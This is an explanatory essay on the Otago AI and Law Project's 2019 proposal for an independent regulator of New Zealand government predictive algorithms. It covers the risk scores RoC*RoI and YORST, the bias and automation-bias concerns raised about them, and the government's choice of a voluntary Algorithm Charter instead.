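# The Otago AI and Law Project's proposal for an independent regulator of government algorithms in New Zealand

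## Government algorithms in New Zealand and the concerns behind the proposal

Government agencies in New Zealand use statistical models to help decide how to manage prisoners and which injury claims to accept without further review. In May 2019 five researchers at the University of Otago recommended that an independent body check such models before agencies adopt them and monitor them afterwards. Their paper, *Government Use of Artificial Intelligence in New Zealand* (Gavaghan, Knott and colleagues, 2019), calls these models "predictive algorithms", meaning procedures that use data on past cases to estimate an unknown fact about a new one. The government instead launched a voluntary Algorithm Charter in July 2020.

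The five made up the Artificial Intelligence and Law in New Zealand Project. Colin Gavaghan taught law and directed a centre on law and emerging technologies, Alistair Knott was a computer scientist, James Maclaurin was a philosopher, and John Zerilli worked in philosophy and law. Joy Liddicoat was first author of the group's February 2019 article in the New Zealand Law Journal. The New Zealand Law Foundation funded the work. According to RNZ's *Govt algorithm use growing, regulation needed* (2019), it was the first study to draw on a $2 million fund for research into how law and policy can keep up with technological change.

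The Otago researchers began with government for practical reasons. They thought regulating Google and Facebook was, if anything, more urgent, but rules for multinational companies take long international negotiation. A state, especially a small one, can change how its own departments behave fairly easily. The companies' models also work in much the same way as the departments' models, so lessons from regulating government should carry over to the companies.

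### The first call for oversight and the government's stocktake

In April 2018 the Immigration Minister, Iain Lees-Galloway, suspended a tool that estimated the likely harm and cost of letting a particular overstayer remain in the country. He had only just learned of the tool, which had been in development for 18 months. Immigration New Zealand denied that it relied on ethnic profiling. There had been earlier disputes over predictive tools. In 2017 it emerged that the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), the state's no-fault injury insurer, was using one to profile its clients. In 2015 the Ministry of Social Development proposed a study to help build a model for predicting which children were at risk of abuse. Anne Tolley, then the minister, refused to allow a trial, saying that children should not be treated as "lab rats".

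Knott, Maclaurin and Zerilli proposed an oversight agency in *Where did it algo wrong?*, a week after the immigration tool was put on hold. The agency would publish a complete list of the predictive tools used in publicly funded bodies, with the inputs, outputs and method of each. It would also report how often each tool was right, whether it was biased against particular groups, whether it could explain its decisions and what training its users got. Nobody seemed to know how many such tools existed. Gavaghan said in Scoop's *Now is the time to consider a regulatory body on AI predictive analytics* (2018) that public information came mainly from media "exposés". At first, the proposed agency would inform and advise. The proposal did not include a power to refuse permission until a year later.

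The government soon supplied part of the missing list. In May 2018, officials asked ministers to commission a review as a first step towards transparency, in the Department of Internal Affairs and Stats NZ's *Review of Government Algorithms*. Fourteen agencies answered a standard set of questions about their systems that winter, and Stats NZ published its *Algorithm Assessment Report* in October 2018. In *The use of algorithms in the New Zealand public sector*, Liddicoat, Gavaghan and colleagues counted 32 algorithms documented in the report.

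The Otago group welcomed the stocktake, with reservations. In a University of Otago statement (2018), Maclaurin said a list "is very different from an audit". The stocktake contained almost nothing on how accurate the algorithms were, what kinds of error they made, or whether the errors affected some groups more than others. Few agencies reported any regular review of tools already in use. Stats NZ asked about models for policy research only in general terms, and asked only for examples of "business rules", which are simple coded instructions such as a payroll calculation. The list seems to have had gaps even in its main field, operational algorithms. It included only one from the Department of Corrections, but Gavaghan and colleagues pointed to another, a scale that estimates the chance that a sex offender will reoffend.

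### What a predictive algorithm is

The Corrections tool that did make the list is a good example of what the researchers wanted overseen. Psychologists at the Department of Justice developed RoC*RoI, short for risk of reconviction times risk of re-imprisonment, in the mid-1990s. It uses about 30 facts about an offender, most of them from the criminal record: age at first offence, the number of convictions for each type of crime, the seriousness of past offences, time spent in prison, and the length of the most recent period out of prison. It also uses age and sex. From these it estimates the probability that the offender will be convicted and imprisoned for new offending within five years.

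The method is logistic regression. The model multiplies each input x by a weight b and adds up the results, z = b0 + b1x1 + b2x2 + …, then converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1 with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A computer finds the weights that best fit a "training set" of past cases whose outcomes are known. Gavaghan and colleagues made this training part of their definition, so a regression from the 1990s and a modern neural network fall into the same class. A model that estimates whether a tax return already filed is fraudulent is also predictive in this sense, even though the unknown fact is not in the future.

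The score has appeared in pre-sentence reports to judges and in reports to the Parole Board. It can also affect a prisoner's security classification and eligibility for rehabilitation programmes, and how closely someone on a community sentence is supervised. Staff weigh it alongside the opinions of case managers, probation officers and psychologists. Stats NZ defended the practice by citing research in which even simple checklists of risk factors predicted reoffending better than trained experts did. That is a serious argument for having such a tool, and the Otago researchers accepted that algorithms often beat people at this kind of task.

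Ethnicity used to be one of the inputs. In 2003, after concern about its "negative connotations", Corrections found that it could set the ethnicity variable to zero, recalibrate the others and keep the same predictive accuracy, because ethnicity correlated so highly with the other inputs. That correlation is also a reason to doubt that the change did much for Māori, who are heavily over-represented in the criminal justice system. The remaining inputs can act as proxies for ethnicity. Emily Keddell, an academic whom Gavaghan and colleagues quoted, argued that age at first offence and the number and frequency of convictions would all over-identify Māori as high risk. Where past policing or sentencing was discriminatory, a model trained on the resulting conviction records will reproduce the effects.

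None of this proves that the score is unfair. One group may score higher because its members are reconvicted more often, although reconviction depends partly on whom the police watch. A 2009 review by Bronwyn Morrison for the Ministry of Justice found that legal factors such as offence seriousness and offending history, together with other factors such as socioeconomic status, explained most but not all of the variation between ethnic groups. To settle the question, one would need to compare the score's error rates for Māori and for everyone else, but the stocktake did not give them.

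Stats NZ had defined an "operational algorithm" as an analytical process that results in, or materially informs, decisions with a significant impact on individuals or groups. This definition is based on a tool's effect on people, while the Otago definition is based on how the tool was built. RoC*RoI fits both. The criteria that rank patients for elective surgery fit only the Stats NZ definition, since they make no forecast that anyone could later check and typically need no training data. The Youth Offending Risk Screening Tool, a police form with boxes to tick and a total to add up, also fits only that definition.

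The narrower class suits a regulator because it makes sense to ask how often each member is wrong and for whom. The police form illustrates a drawback. Before the 2017 election, the National Party proposed using the form's score to help select young offenders for boot camps. Critics objected that Māori would fill the camps and that the form counted the conduct of a young person's family and friends. Gavaghan and colleagues conceded that rules aimed only at AI would probably not cover a tool like this, and suggested that some regulation should be based on potential harm, whatever the technology.

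### The five concerns

The first concern was accuracy, because the public had no systematic way of finding out how well the models worked. Often they work only moderately well. A common measure, the "area under the curve", gives the chance that a model will score a randomly chosen reoffender above a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Random guessing scores 0.5, and many fields accept 0.7. The agencies in the stocktake had described no significant adverse decision that a machine made alone, and they usually automated approvals and opportunities. Accuracy still matters in those cases, because an inaccurate model will pass over people who need help. The Ministry of Social Development uses an algorithm to refer the 40 percent of school-leavers with the highest risk ratings to a support service, so a teenager it wrongly places in the other 60 percent gets no referral by that route.

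The second concern was human control, on which the researchers disagreed most plainly with the government. Stats NZ had found it reassuring that people, not computers, make almost all significant decisions. But people who supervise a machine that is usually right tend to stop checking it (automation complacency), and they may trust it over other evidence, including their own senses (automation bias). Experts are about as susceptible as novices, and training helps little. A rule that requires a "human in the loop" can therefore become what Gavaghan and colleagues called a "regulatory placebo", a safeguard that reassures people without protecting them. The danger grows as the tool improves, until the tool so far outperforms people that their inattention no longer matters.

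This was a change of mind, or at least of emphasis, from a year earlier, when Knott and colleagues had written that "the solution is good training of human case workers". The newer view relies heavily on studies of pilots, drivers and ships' crews, who must watch a machine minute by minute. It is unclear how far the findings apply to a probation officer who has an afternoon to read a file. For desk work, the researchers relied on accounts such as Virginia Eubanks's, which describes child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania who felt tempted to move their own risk estimates towards the model's.

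The researchers also wanted people to keep some role in the process. A model can't account for facts outside its inputs. New Zealand's Court of Appeal once gave the example of an offender left tetraplegic by an accident after release, whose actuarial score would no longer mean much. The researchers suggested that officials form their own view before looking at the algorithm's output, though they wanted evidence that this works. When Parliament gives a discretion to a particular official, that official may also be acting unlawfully by merely rubber-stamping a score.

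An algorithm can lack transparency because nobody can follow the model or because its owner keeps it secret. Deep neural networks are far harder to follow than a regression with 30 inputs. Secrecy had already led to a court case in the United States, where Eric Loomis could not find out how COMPAS, a commercial risk score that a judge considered at his sentencing, weighed its factors. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his challenge in 2016. As far as Gavaghan and colleagues knew, New Zealand agencies had avoided this problem by building their own tools or buying from local firms willing to publish the details. The researchers asked only for explanations of which factors counted in a tool's prediction and how much. Human officials can explain their own decisions in this way, even though they cannot describe the mental processes behind them.

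COMPAS is also the standard example of bias in such tools. The news organisation ProPublica showed that, among defendants in a Florida county who did not go on to reoffend, the tool had rated 42 percent of black defendants as medium or high risk, against 22 percent of white defendants. The company that made it answered that a score meant the same thing whatever a person's race, since 61 percent of black defendants and 60 percent of white defendants who scored seven reoffended. Both findings can be true, because when groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally cannot meet both standards of fairness at once. An agency's promise of a fair algorithm is therefore vague unless the agency says which kind of fairness it means. The Otago researchers wanted agencies to make that choice case by case.

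Privacy was the last of the five concerns. Under data protection law, an agency should collect personal information for a stated purpose and use it only for that purpose, but predictive modelling benefits from using old data in new ways. Removing names protects people less than it once did, because the spread of shared datasets makes it easier to identify them. Models also produce new information about people, such as a suspicion of fraud, and in 2019 it was unclear what rights anyone had over such inferences.

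### The law that already applied

New Zealand had no general statute on algorithmic decisions, though a Bill then before Parliament would let people ask for human review of automated arrangements for paying fines. Older laws applied to government algorithms, but Liddicoat and colleagues remarked that the stocktake had barely mentioned these laws.

The Official Information Act 1982 entitles people to written reasons for decisions that government agencies make about them. In a case about a different requirement to give reasons, the High Court held that reasons must allow both a reviewing body and the people with an interest in the decision to understand its basis. Liddicoat and colleagues saw no reason why the Act should not cover decisions made with an algorithm's help, but no court had yet considered the question.

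Under the Privacy Act 1993, which Parliament replaced in 2020, people could see the personal information an agency held about them and ask for corrections, and the agency had to take reasonable steps to ensure that information was accurate before using it. People also had to be able to understand the information they received. In 2018 a tribunal ordered the Australasian College of Surgeons to give an unsuccessful requester the key to the coded scores in his file, because he could not interpret them without it. The Act's weak point was its remedies, since a complainant usually had to prove harm as well as a breach. In 2010 the Privacy Commissioner found that a fully automated transfer between a debt collector and a credit reporter had breached the accuracy principle, but the complaint still failed because harm was not established.

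The Human Rights Act 1993 prohibits discrimination on grounds including race, sex and age. It covers indirect discrimination, so an algorithm that omits ethnicity but disadvantages Māori through other inputs could in principle breach it. The New Zealand Bill of Rights Act 1990 gives people a right to freedom from discrimination by the state, subject to limits that the government can justify as reasonable. RoC*RoI still uses age and sex, and whether the government could justify this would probably depend largely on whether those inputs improve the score's accuracy. Corrections would struggle to defend putting ethnicity back, because it has shown that the score works as well without it.

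A prisoner could use these laws to ask why he received his score, but he could not readily use them to find out whether the score is wrong more often for Māori than for other prisoners. This limit on individual rights became a central part of the case for a regulator.

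## The proposed regulator, its powers and the case for it

A right against discrimination is of little use to people who do not know that an algorithm has scored them. Those who do know may lack the time, money or expertise to object, and people subject to prison and welfare decisions seldom have much economic or political power. Gavaghan and colleagues drew this argument partly from the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, who warned against relying on individual rights to deal with group harms.

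Even a well-informed complainant with a good lawyer would struggle to detect harm to a group. ProPublica found the racial gap in COMPAS's errors by comparing the scores of more than 10,000 defendants with what they did over the next two years, and no defendant could have found it in his own file. In an article for The Conversation, members of the Otago project suggested that public evaluations of government tools should arguably give separate results for particular sub-populations.

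Outsiders such as ProPublica can sometimes do this work without a regulator, but getting the data is difficult. The Brennan Center, an American legal institute, asked the New York police about their predictive software in June 2016. The police refused to hand over everything it wanted, so it sued and won most of its case in December 2017. In New Zealand, someone asked the Department of Corrections in November 2018 how staff could override a RoC*RoI score. No answer was public when the Otago researchers finished writing in 2019. A regulator with the power to demand information would not have to rely on an agency's goodwill or wait for a court.

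### Checks inside an agency

An agency already holds the data on its own models, so it could look for these harms itself. The Ministry of Social Development had made a start with the Privacy, Human Rights and Ethics Framework (PHRaE), a questionnaire it developed with Tim Dare of the University of Auckland. Staff fill it in while designing a new use of personal information. They set out their aim, who might benefit or suffer, whether the use is legal, whether it matches the purpose for which the ministry collected the information, and whether it would discriminate against anyone. An adviser works with them throughout, and formal reviews take place before detailed design begins and when the design is final.

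Gavaghan and colleagues thought ministries should use tools like this. Designers can fix a problem easily if they find it early, and the questions prompt data scientists and policy analysts to discuss the parts of each other's work they are likely to misunderstand. The process also leaves a record of what staff decided and why.

The weakness of the Ministry of Social Development's framework is that an official who wants a project to go ahead can accept a risk that falls on other people. According to the ministry's 2017 draft overview, *The Privacy, Human Rights and Ethics (PHRaE) Framework*, staff should have addressed each significant risk by the final review, or the project's "business owner" should have accepted it. The ministry's more recent *Using personal information responsibly* says that the ministry may stop a proposal if staff cannot reduce the risks enough, but the ministry is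 still judging its own project.

Some harms also appear only once a tool is in use, after the design reviews are over. The University of Otago (2019) pointed to an American algorithm that had been used in the youth justice system for years before anyone discovered that its accuracy had never been properly tested. In 2019 no outsider had yet reviewed PHRaE's results either. The researchers wanted to keep in-house questionnaires and back them up with an independent regulator.

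### The eight steps

They sketched one way of combining the two. The process would begin whenever an agency wanted to design or buy a new algorithmic tool, or use an existing one for a new purpose.

1. The agency assesses its proposal with a framework like PHRaE. There could be one framework for all of government or a separate one for each agency, and the regulator could help to write them.
2. The agency produces a report covering accuracy, privacy, human rights compliance and transparency.
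3. If the agency's internal reviewers are not satisfied, staff revise the proposal and resubmit it.
4. Once the reviewers are satisfied, the agency sends a report to the regulator, including a rating of the tool's accuracy.
5. If the regulator sees no new risks, or thinks the agency will manage them adequately, the agency can go ahead.
6. Otherwise the regulator can demand more information or set conditions. In rare cases it can refuse permission to build, buy or use the tool.
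7. The regulator keeps a register of predictive algorithms in use. Agencies keep assessing their tools and report back every year or every three years, as the regulator requires.
8. The regulator publishes an annual report that lists the inputs and outputs of each algorithm on the register, except where this would help people to "game" it.

The exception in the last step would suit a model that detects tax fraud. If people knew that unusually large losses in consecutive years raised suspicion, some would spread their false claims differently. There is much less reason to hide the inputs of RoC*RoI, because offenders cannot change their age at first offence.

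The regulator would also publish guidelines on good practice. Agencies would do most of the work, which should keep the regulator fairly small, but they would need to allow staff time and perhaps training for it. Because the stocktake had listed so few algorithms, Gavaghan and colleagues thought extending the scheme to tools already in use might not be especially burdensome.

The drawback of this division of labour is that the regulator would start from the agency's own account, including its accuracy figure. The researchers suggested elsewhere that technical experts at the regulator could validate accuracy, but none of the eight steps requires this. The steps also don't make clear what happens if a tool passes its first review but later turns out to be inaccurate or unfair. The researchers compared the repeat checks to a "warrant of fitness", New Zealand's regular vehicle inspection. A car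 that fails has to come off the road until it is repaired, so the researchers may have intended the regulator to have a similar power, but they did not say so.

### An illustration: the youth offending form

The Youth Offending Risk Screening Tool (YORST), a police form that the National Party wanted to use for boot camps, illustrates how the steps might work. The example is hypothetical because no such regulator existed, and it assumes that the regulator's remit would cover a paper form.

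Police used the form to manage the cases of young people at risk of offending. A 2010 review by Elaine Mossman found that the factors it measures are reliable indicators of reoffending. National's plan would also have used the score to help decide who was a "Young Serious Offender". According to the Equal Justice Project's *POLITICS WEEK* (2017), the category covered anyone who had committed an offence with a maximum sentence of at least 14 years, had scored 70 or more on the form, and had seriously offended again after time in custody. Judges could add others who posed a significant risk. National expected the category to cover about 150 people and planned to send 50 a year to an army-run camp, according to RNZ's *PM pledges to send young criminals to military camp* (2017). Those in the category would also lose the chance of early release, and anyone who failed to finish the camp would serve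 an adult prison sentence instead.

In National's favour, nobody would have entered the category on a score alone. But the score could have put one teenager in the category and kept another with an identical record out. Critics had objected to the questions about family and friends. Those questions make sense when police are working out what help a teenager needs, but under the plan the answers could have raised a teenager's score over the 70-point threshold and led to harsher treatment.

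The agency's own assessment should reveal this, because staff would have to compare the purpose for which police collected the information with its new purpose. They might then drop the family questions, but they would have to find out how much accuracy the form lost and whether 70 was still a sensible threshold.

The accuracy rating would need new work in any case. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 young people score 70 or more and that 50 of them would not have reoffended. If police use the score to offer mentoring, at worst 50 teenagers get help they didn't need. If the score helps to decide who goes to a camp for up to a year, the same 50 errors are far more serious. The form is equally accurate in both cases, but an error rate that is acceptable for offering mentoring may be too high for deciding who goes to a camp. This is why the researchers wanted new uses, as well as new algorithms,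 to trigger a review.

On these facts, the regulator could hardly approve the proposal without scrutiny. It could ask for error rates for Māori and non-Māori teenagers, or make approval conditional on removing the family questions. It could also refuse to let the score be part of the test. The government could still have set up its camps and chosen young people by their offences alone. If the regulator did approve the new use, it would add that use to the register and require regular reports on the results.

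If the regulator had refused, an unelected body would have obstructed a policy that a party had campaigned on in an election. Parliament could then have written the 70-point threshold into law. Gavaghan and colleagues were unsure whether it was politically viable even to require a fresh PHRaE assessment for each new use of an old tool. The regulator's main contribution in such a case might have been to publish the error rates before Parliament voted. The wider policy returned in June 2024, when the New Zealand Cabinet took up a similar category of offender in *Young Serious Offender Declaration and Military-Style Academies*.

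### Medicines, hazardous substances and assisted reproduction

The powers in the proposal have precedents in New Zealand law. Under the Medicines Act 1981, a new medicine must be assessed for safety, quality and efficacy and receive the Minister of Health's consent before anyone can advertise or supply it. Manufacturers and importers must then report substantial adverse events, and the authorities can withdraw a medicine that proves unsafe or ineffective. The American legal scholar Andrew Tutt had proposed a similar agency for algorithms, which would approve the riskiest ones for particular uses, with legal sanctions for "off-label" use. Gavaghan and colleagues liked this idea because an algorithm approved for something harmless could easily end up being used for something sensitive.

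The Otago researchers accepted that drug-style approval might seem excessive for software, but argued that a biased or inaccurate model can also do great harm when it influences who leaves prison or which children the state removes from their families. That argument does not cover the many government tools with much lower stakes. Gavaghan told RNZ that automating some simple, low-risk decisions was perhaps not a big problem, but that decisions such as who gets to stay in the country should receive closer scrutiny.

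New Zealand's 1996 law on hazardous substances offers a way to separate low-risk proposals from higher-risk ones. Officials classify substances by properties such as explosiveness, flammability and toxicity. Substances below the minimum levels fall outside the scheme, while the rest need approval, with requirements that depend on the degree of hazard. The fifth of the eight steps would similarly let low-risk proposals through quickly.

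The comparison is weaker on measurement, since a laboratory can test whether a liquid is flammable but there is no agreed scale for the harm an algorithm might do. Canada had a rough substitute in its directive on automated decisions, which ranks systems by how long their effects last and how hard they are to reverse. The directive applies to systems that federal agencies developed or bought after 1 April 2020. Canada introduced it through existing public-sector rules, without a new regulator.

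Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute had suggested a gentler role, an independent "trusted third party". It would examine systems that companies wanted to keep secret, including the reasons for particular decisions, without exposing trade secrets. Gavaghan and colleagues thought New Zealand would not need this as long as its agencies kept avoiding secret algorithms.

The researchers modelled the regulator's membership on the committee that develops policy on assisted reproduction. By law, that committee must include experts in reproductive procedures and research, ethics and law, as well as people who can speak for consumers and for children. It must also have at least one Māori member with expertise in Māori customary values and practice. The algorithm regulator would include computer scientists, data analysts, lawyers and ethicists, with some input from the people most likely to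 suffer from bad decisions. The researchers considered it essential to have a member who could speak about Māori experience of these systems.

One or two seats would not give Māori much control, however. The researchers also called for wide consultation with Māori and Pacific communities. The stocktake had found little if any evidence that agencies had consulted the Māori affected by their algorithms.

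### Acting before harm occurs

Courts could develop rules for government algorithms, but they have to wait for someone to bring a case and then decide it largely on its own facts. New Zealand is small and produces few test cases. Parliament can act in advance, but it works slowly and can't examine every model. Gavaghan and colleagues adopted the American lawyer Matthew Scherer's argument that a specialist agency avoids these problems because it can employ experts, investigate on its own initiative and step in before anyone is harmed.

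A later case involving the police gives this argument some support. The police had set up an independent panel to review their use of new technology (New Zealand Police, 2021), and Gavaghan chaired it. According to RNZ (2021), the members were "very concerned" about an algorithm that would have helped officers decide how to deal with motorists at the roadside. Gavaghan feared it would carry historic biases into future policing. The police told him they were not taking it any further.

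Outside experts had warned about the tool before police used it at the roadside. But they sat on a peer-review panel that the police had set up themselves, and an agency that invites criticism is probably more willing to listen to it than one that would rather avoid review. The episode is therefore weaker evidence that a reviewer needs the power to refuse approval. The case for that power depends mostly on the unwilling agencies.

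The main drawback that Gavaghan and colleagues conceded was weak democratic accountability, because voters cannot remove a regulator. They suggested limiting the decisions it could make and requiring it to consult before setting policy. But a regulator that can decide very little is close to being an adviser. The medicines scheme leaves the final decision to an elected minister, which would partly address the accountability problem. For government algorithms, though, that minister might belong to the Cabinet that wanted the tool.

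The researchers also warned that a regulator with strong powers would need the capacity to check that agencies were obeying it. They expected arguments over whether a purpose was new enough to need a fresh review. An agency that wanted to avoid scrutiny would have a reason to claim that its purpose was not new enough.

### The reaction, and how firm the proposal was

The Science Media Centre's *Government use of Artificial Intelligence* collected comments from three academics when the proposal came out. Amy Fletcher, a political scientist at the University of Canterbury, was the most supportive. She thought that without robust regulation and better understanding of technology in the public service, the country risked reinforcing inequality and systemic racism. Benjamin Liu, who taught commercial law at the University of Auckland, welcomed the timing but did not say whether he wanted a regulator.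 He stressed the benefits of AI, citing police in New Delhi who had found 3,000 missing children in four days with facial recognition. He favoured new rules "when the need arises".

David Parry, a computer scientist at Auckland University of Technology, thought the researchers had understated the risks. In his view, it takes open, well-designed trials to tell whether an algorithm is valuable, because inspecting it and checking that it complies with rules cannot show this. He wanted a regulator that worked like a medicines agency. It would require independent studies showing that an algorithm was effective, and proof that staff were using it correctly. It would also monitor outcomes and be able to stop an algorithm.

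Parry had a good point about evidence. The agency that wanted the tool would supply the accuracy rating in the Otago procedure, and even an honest rating would measure only how well the tool predicts. A model could predict reoffending well but do nothing to reduce it if staff ignored the score or had no useful help to offer. A trial could compare outcomes with and without the tool, but it can be hard to get ministers to approve trials, as Anne Tolley's "lab rats" remark in 2015 showed. Parry and the Otago group agreed more about monitoring and the power to refuse than his criticism might suggest.

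The researchers' public statements were firmer than their detailed recommendations. They called a new independent body "essential" in The Conversation, but wrote in the full study that the government "should consider" establishing one. They preferred a "relatively 'hard-edged'" regulator that could demand answers and refuse permission, but added that even a light-touch agency could serve an important function.

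The project offered no budget or detailed proposal for the regulator's form, leaving open where it would sit and how it would enforce its decisions. It explained that there were very few foreign examples to learn from. Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, for instance, was new and on course to become an adviser rather than a regulator. The project also allowed that an existing body might take on the job, presumably with more money. Netsafe, a non-profit organisation, had set a precedent by becoming the first stop for complaints under the Harmful Digital Communications Act 2015.

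## Why the government chose a voluntary charter

The University of Otago announced the proposal on 27 May 2019, and officials responded on 6 June. In Stats NZ's *Responding to the Algorithm Assessment report* (2019), they told the Minister of Statistics, James Shaw, that they had "considered and excluded" an independent regulator "at this time". They supported one in principle for the future, but first wanted "a solid basis of experience and evidence" for designing it. A footnote cited the Otago study.

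The briefing was mainly about how to respond to the 2018 stocktake. Stats NZ had sent agencies a draft the same week the Otago study came out, so the study probably arrived too late to influence the choice of options. Officials discussed the proposed regulator in a single paragraph and did not estimate its cost or list its benefits and risks, though they did for four other options.

### The four options

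Under the status quo, each agency would respond to the stocktake as it saw fit. Under a mandated action plan, ministers would direct departments to adopt specific processes, perhaps starting with only the algorithms that significantly affect individuals. Under a voluntary charter, agencies could sign a set of guidelines and decide for themselves how to follow them. Capacity building would mean training the government's data analysts in ethics and eventually setting up a professional body for them.

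Officials scored each option from 0 to 3 on four criteria.

| Option | Fit with the stocktake's recommendations | Immediate resource implications | Fit with data priorities | Foundation for the data system | Total out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mandated action plan | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Voluntary charter | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Capacity building | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 |

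Stats NZ recommended the charter together with capacity building. It acknowledged that the mandated plan had scored higher than the charter, but said there was "limited appetite" for the plan among agencies. These agencies, which the plan would have bound, had told officials that their current arrangements were good enough and that they had few staff to spare.

The totals are weaker evidence for the mandated plan than they look. In the resources column, Stats NZ gave the plan 3 for needing a high level of resources, the charter 1 for needing a medium level, and the status quo 0 for needing nothing extra. It therefore appears to have awarded more points to options that needed more resources. Without that column, the plan and the charter tie at 7, and capacity building scores 8. If the column is reversed, so that the option needing the fewest resources earns 3 points, the charter and capacity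 building tie at 9 and the plan stays on 7. Officials may have recommended the right two options by their own criteria, even though their table suggested otherwise.

Officials also had practical reasons to prefer the charter. Existing staff could produce it, whereas the mandated plan needed Cabinet's agreement. Agencies had said that their culture needed to change, and officials hoped that a public commitment from each chief executive would help. Agencies might do a poor job of mandatory steps they saw no value in. But Stats NZ warned Shaw that people might consider the charter "too low impact", that its progress would be hard to monitor, and that some agencies might do much less than others.

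### The consultation

Ministers endorsed the recommendation that June. Stats NZ then consulted 28 agencies on a draft and received written comments from 17, according to its *Responding to feedback on the Algorithm Charter* (2019). In many of the comments, agencies objected that the charter did too little, while other agencies objected just as firmly that the mandated plan went too far. The draft Shaw released publicly on 17 October covered only operational algorithms and would have given signatories five years to implement it.

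By the end of December, 34 submissions had arrived, 12 from individuals and 22 from organisations. Stats NZ's *An Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* (2020) summarises them. About two-thirds called a charter an important step forward, but 14 submitters said that building trust would take more than a charter. Ten wanted a body to advise or oversee agencies. Their suggestions included a central list of algorithms, a new regulator, and a role for the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies.

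The University of Otago, one of the ten, repeated its proposal for a regulator, although the passage that Stats NZ quoted did not mention a power to refuse permission.

Te Mana Raraunga, a Māori data sovereignty network of more than 100 researchers, practitioners and entrepreneurs, wanted more than the Otago group did. Its *Submission on the Review of the Draft Algorithm Charter* (2020) called a voluntary charter "insufficient to protect Māori rights and interests". The network wanted regulation with means of accountability and redress, and Māori governance of data at every level. Much of the draft concerned transparency, but the people affected by a decision can still find it unjust after an agency explains exactly how it was made. The draft also left agencies to hold themselves to account. It had them check for bias "periodically", without saying how often, and gave people no redress if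 a check found bias.

Other submitters wanted to make the commitments binding. InternetNZ's *Draft Algorithm Charter* (2020) recommended requiring every agency with operational algorithms to accept the charter and undergo independent review. InternetNZ, the non-profit that runs the .nz domain, also wanted an agency to hear appeals against automated decisions. The New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties' *Submission Algorithm Charter* (2019) objected to the five-year timetable, because agencies had been using algorithms for decades, and asked for a regulator that could compel cooperation. The council suggested placing the regulator within the police or the courts, though the police would have been an awkward choice because they use algorithms themselves.

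In February 2020, officials turned down the request for a new body. They did add a contact point for public inquiries and a channel for challenging decisions. They also proposed to widen the charter to all algorithms, starting with new ones. Agencies would make their existing algorithms comply within five years. In the meantime, the Government Chief Data Steward, who leads data policy across government, would publish a quarterly list of signatories' new algorithms.

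### What survived into the final charter

The wider scope lasted about two weeks. By 27 February some agencies, including heavy users of data, had said they would not sign a charter that covered every algorithm, according to Stats NZ's *Feedback from agencies on the Algorithm Charter* (2020). Officials gave ministers four versions to choose from. Then the COVID-19 lockdown delayed the work, and by July Stats NZ had decided instead that each agency would rate the risk of its own algorithms.

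The charter's final text appears in Stats NZ's *Releasing the Algorithm Charter* (2020). An agency first rates the likelihood that an algorithm will cause harm as improbable, occasional or probable. It then rates the potential impact as low, moderate or high, depending on how serious the decisions are and how many people they reach. Together these give a risk rating. The agency "must" apply the charter to a high-risk algorithm, "should" apply it to a moderate-risk one and "could" apply it to a low-risk one.

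The commitments themselves hardly changed between February and July. Signatories undertake to:

- explain how algorithms inform decisions, for example in plain English documents
- embed a te ao Māori perspective (a Māori view of the world) in developing and using algorithms, consistent with the principles of the Treaty of Waitangi
- engage with people who have an interest in the algorithms, and consult those affected
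- understand the limits of their data, and identify and manage bias
- have algorithms regularly peer reviewed for unintended consequences, and act on the results
- name a contact point, provide a way to challenge decisions, and explain what part people play in them.

The final charter left out the five-year deadline for existing algorithms. One advantage was that it treated old and new tools alike, so a high-risk algorithm already in use, such as the RoC*RoI reoffending score, could come under the charter as soon as its agency signed. But the charter set no other deadline, so an agency could take as long as it liked to assess its tools. The quarterly list also disappeared. It had never been part of the charter's wording, and officials did not mention it when they sent Shaw the final version.

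RoC*RoI also shows what the charter lacks. The Department of Corrections signed it, and would presumably rate a score that can affect parole as high risk. The department would then have to manage bias and arrange peer review, but it would not have to publish the score's error rates for Māori and for everyone else, or choose reviewers from outside the department. No independent body would check the risk rating, and the charter contains no penalty for breaking a commitment. Stats NZ modelled the charter on an earlier one about making government information accessible to disabled people. That charter requires signatories to report on their progress every six months, but the Algorithm Charter does not.

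A few agencies complained that the risk categories were too vague to apply. Officials answered that the charter was a public commitment to good practice, and that they would publish worked examples. They also expected criticism for letting agencies rate themselves, but said that in their experience agencies "have the best interests of the public in mind" and know the most about their own tools. The people who run a model often do have the best idea of how it might go wrong, but even well-meaning officials can underrate a risk. Stats NZ promised to review the charter, including the self-assessment, after a year.

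Shaw launched the charter in July 2020 with 21 signatories. According to Shaw, the government was the first in the world to set standards for public agencies' use of algorithms. But Canada's directive on automated decisions had covered new federal systems since April. Ten of the 14 agencies in the 2018 stocktake signed the charter at its launch. The other four were the police, the Ministry of Health, the Customs Service, and the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment, which includes Immigration New Zealand. So the charter did not at first cover Immigration New Zealand, whose overstayer tool had prompted the first call for oversight, or the police, who used the youth offending form. Of the four, all but Customs are now listed as signatories in data.govt.nz's *Algorithm charter for Aotearoa New Zealand*.

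The charter names the Otago study as one of its foundations and recommends the study's discussion of what a predictive algorithm is. The government used the researchers' analysis but did not adopt their main recommendation.

### Was it too early for a regulator?

Officials had a reasonable case for waiting. France had put algorithmic transparency into law, and Stats NZ reported that French agencies were struggling to apply the law to algorithms they already used. The Otago researchers had found very few foreign regulators to learn from. A government that legislates before it knows which checks work may burden agencies without protecting anyone. If it waits, it can still add a regulator later, and officials stressed that nothing in their plan prevented this.

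The legal scholar Chris Reed had made a related argument about AI in general. He wrote that a regulator needs a defined field and a set of principles for reducing risks, and that it cannot have these until the risks are at least partly known. Gavaghan and colleagues replied that a regulator could surely act without a detailed list of risks. They added that the argument had little force against their own proposal, because the risks of government prediction were already known.

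This reply is stronger against Reed's argument than against Stats NZ's. Officials wanted experience of governing algorithms, and did not claim that the risks were unknown. A government can know that a score may be biased without knowing how often to review it or how many staff a regulator would need.

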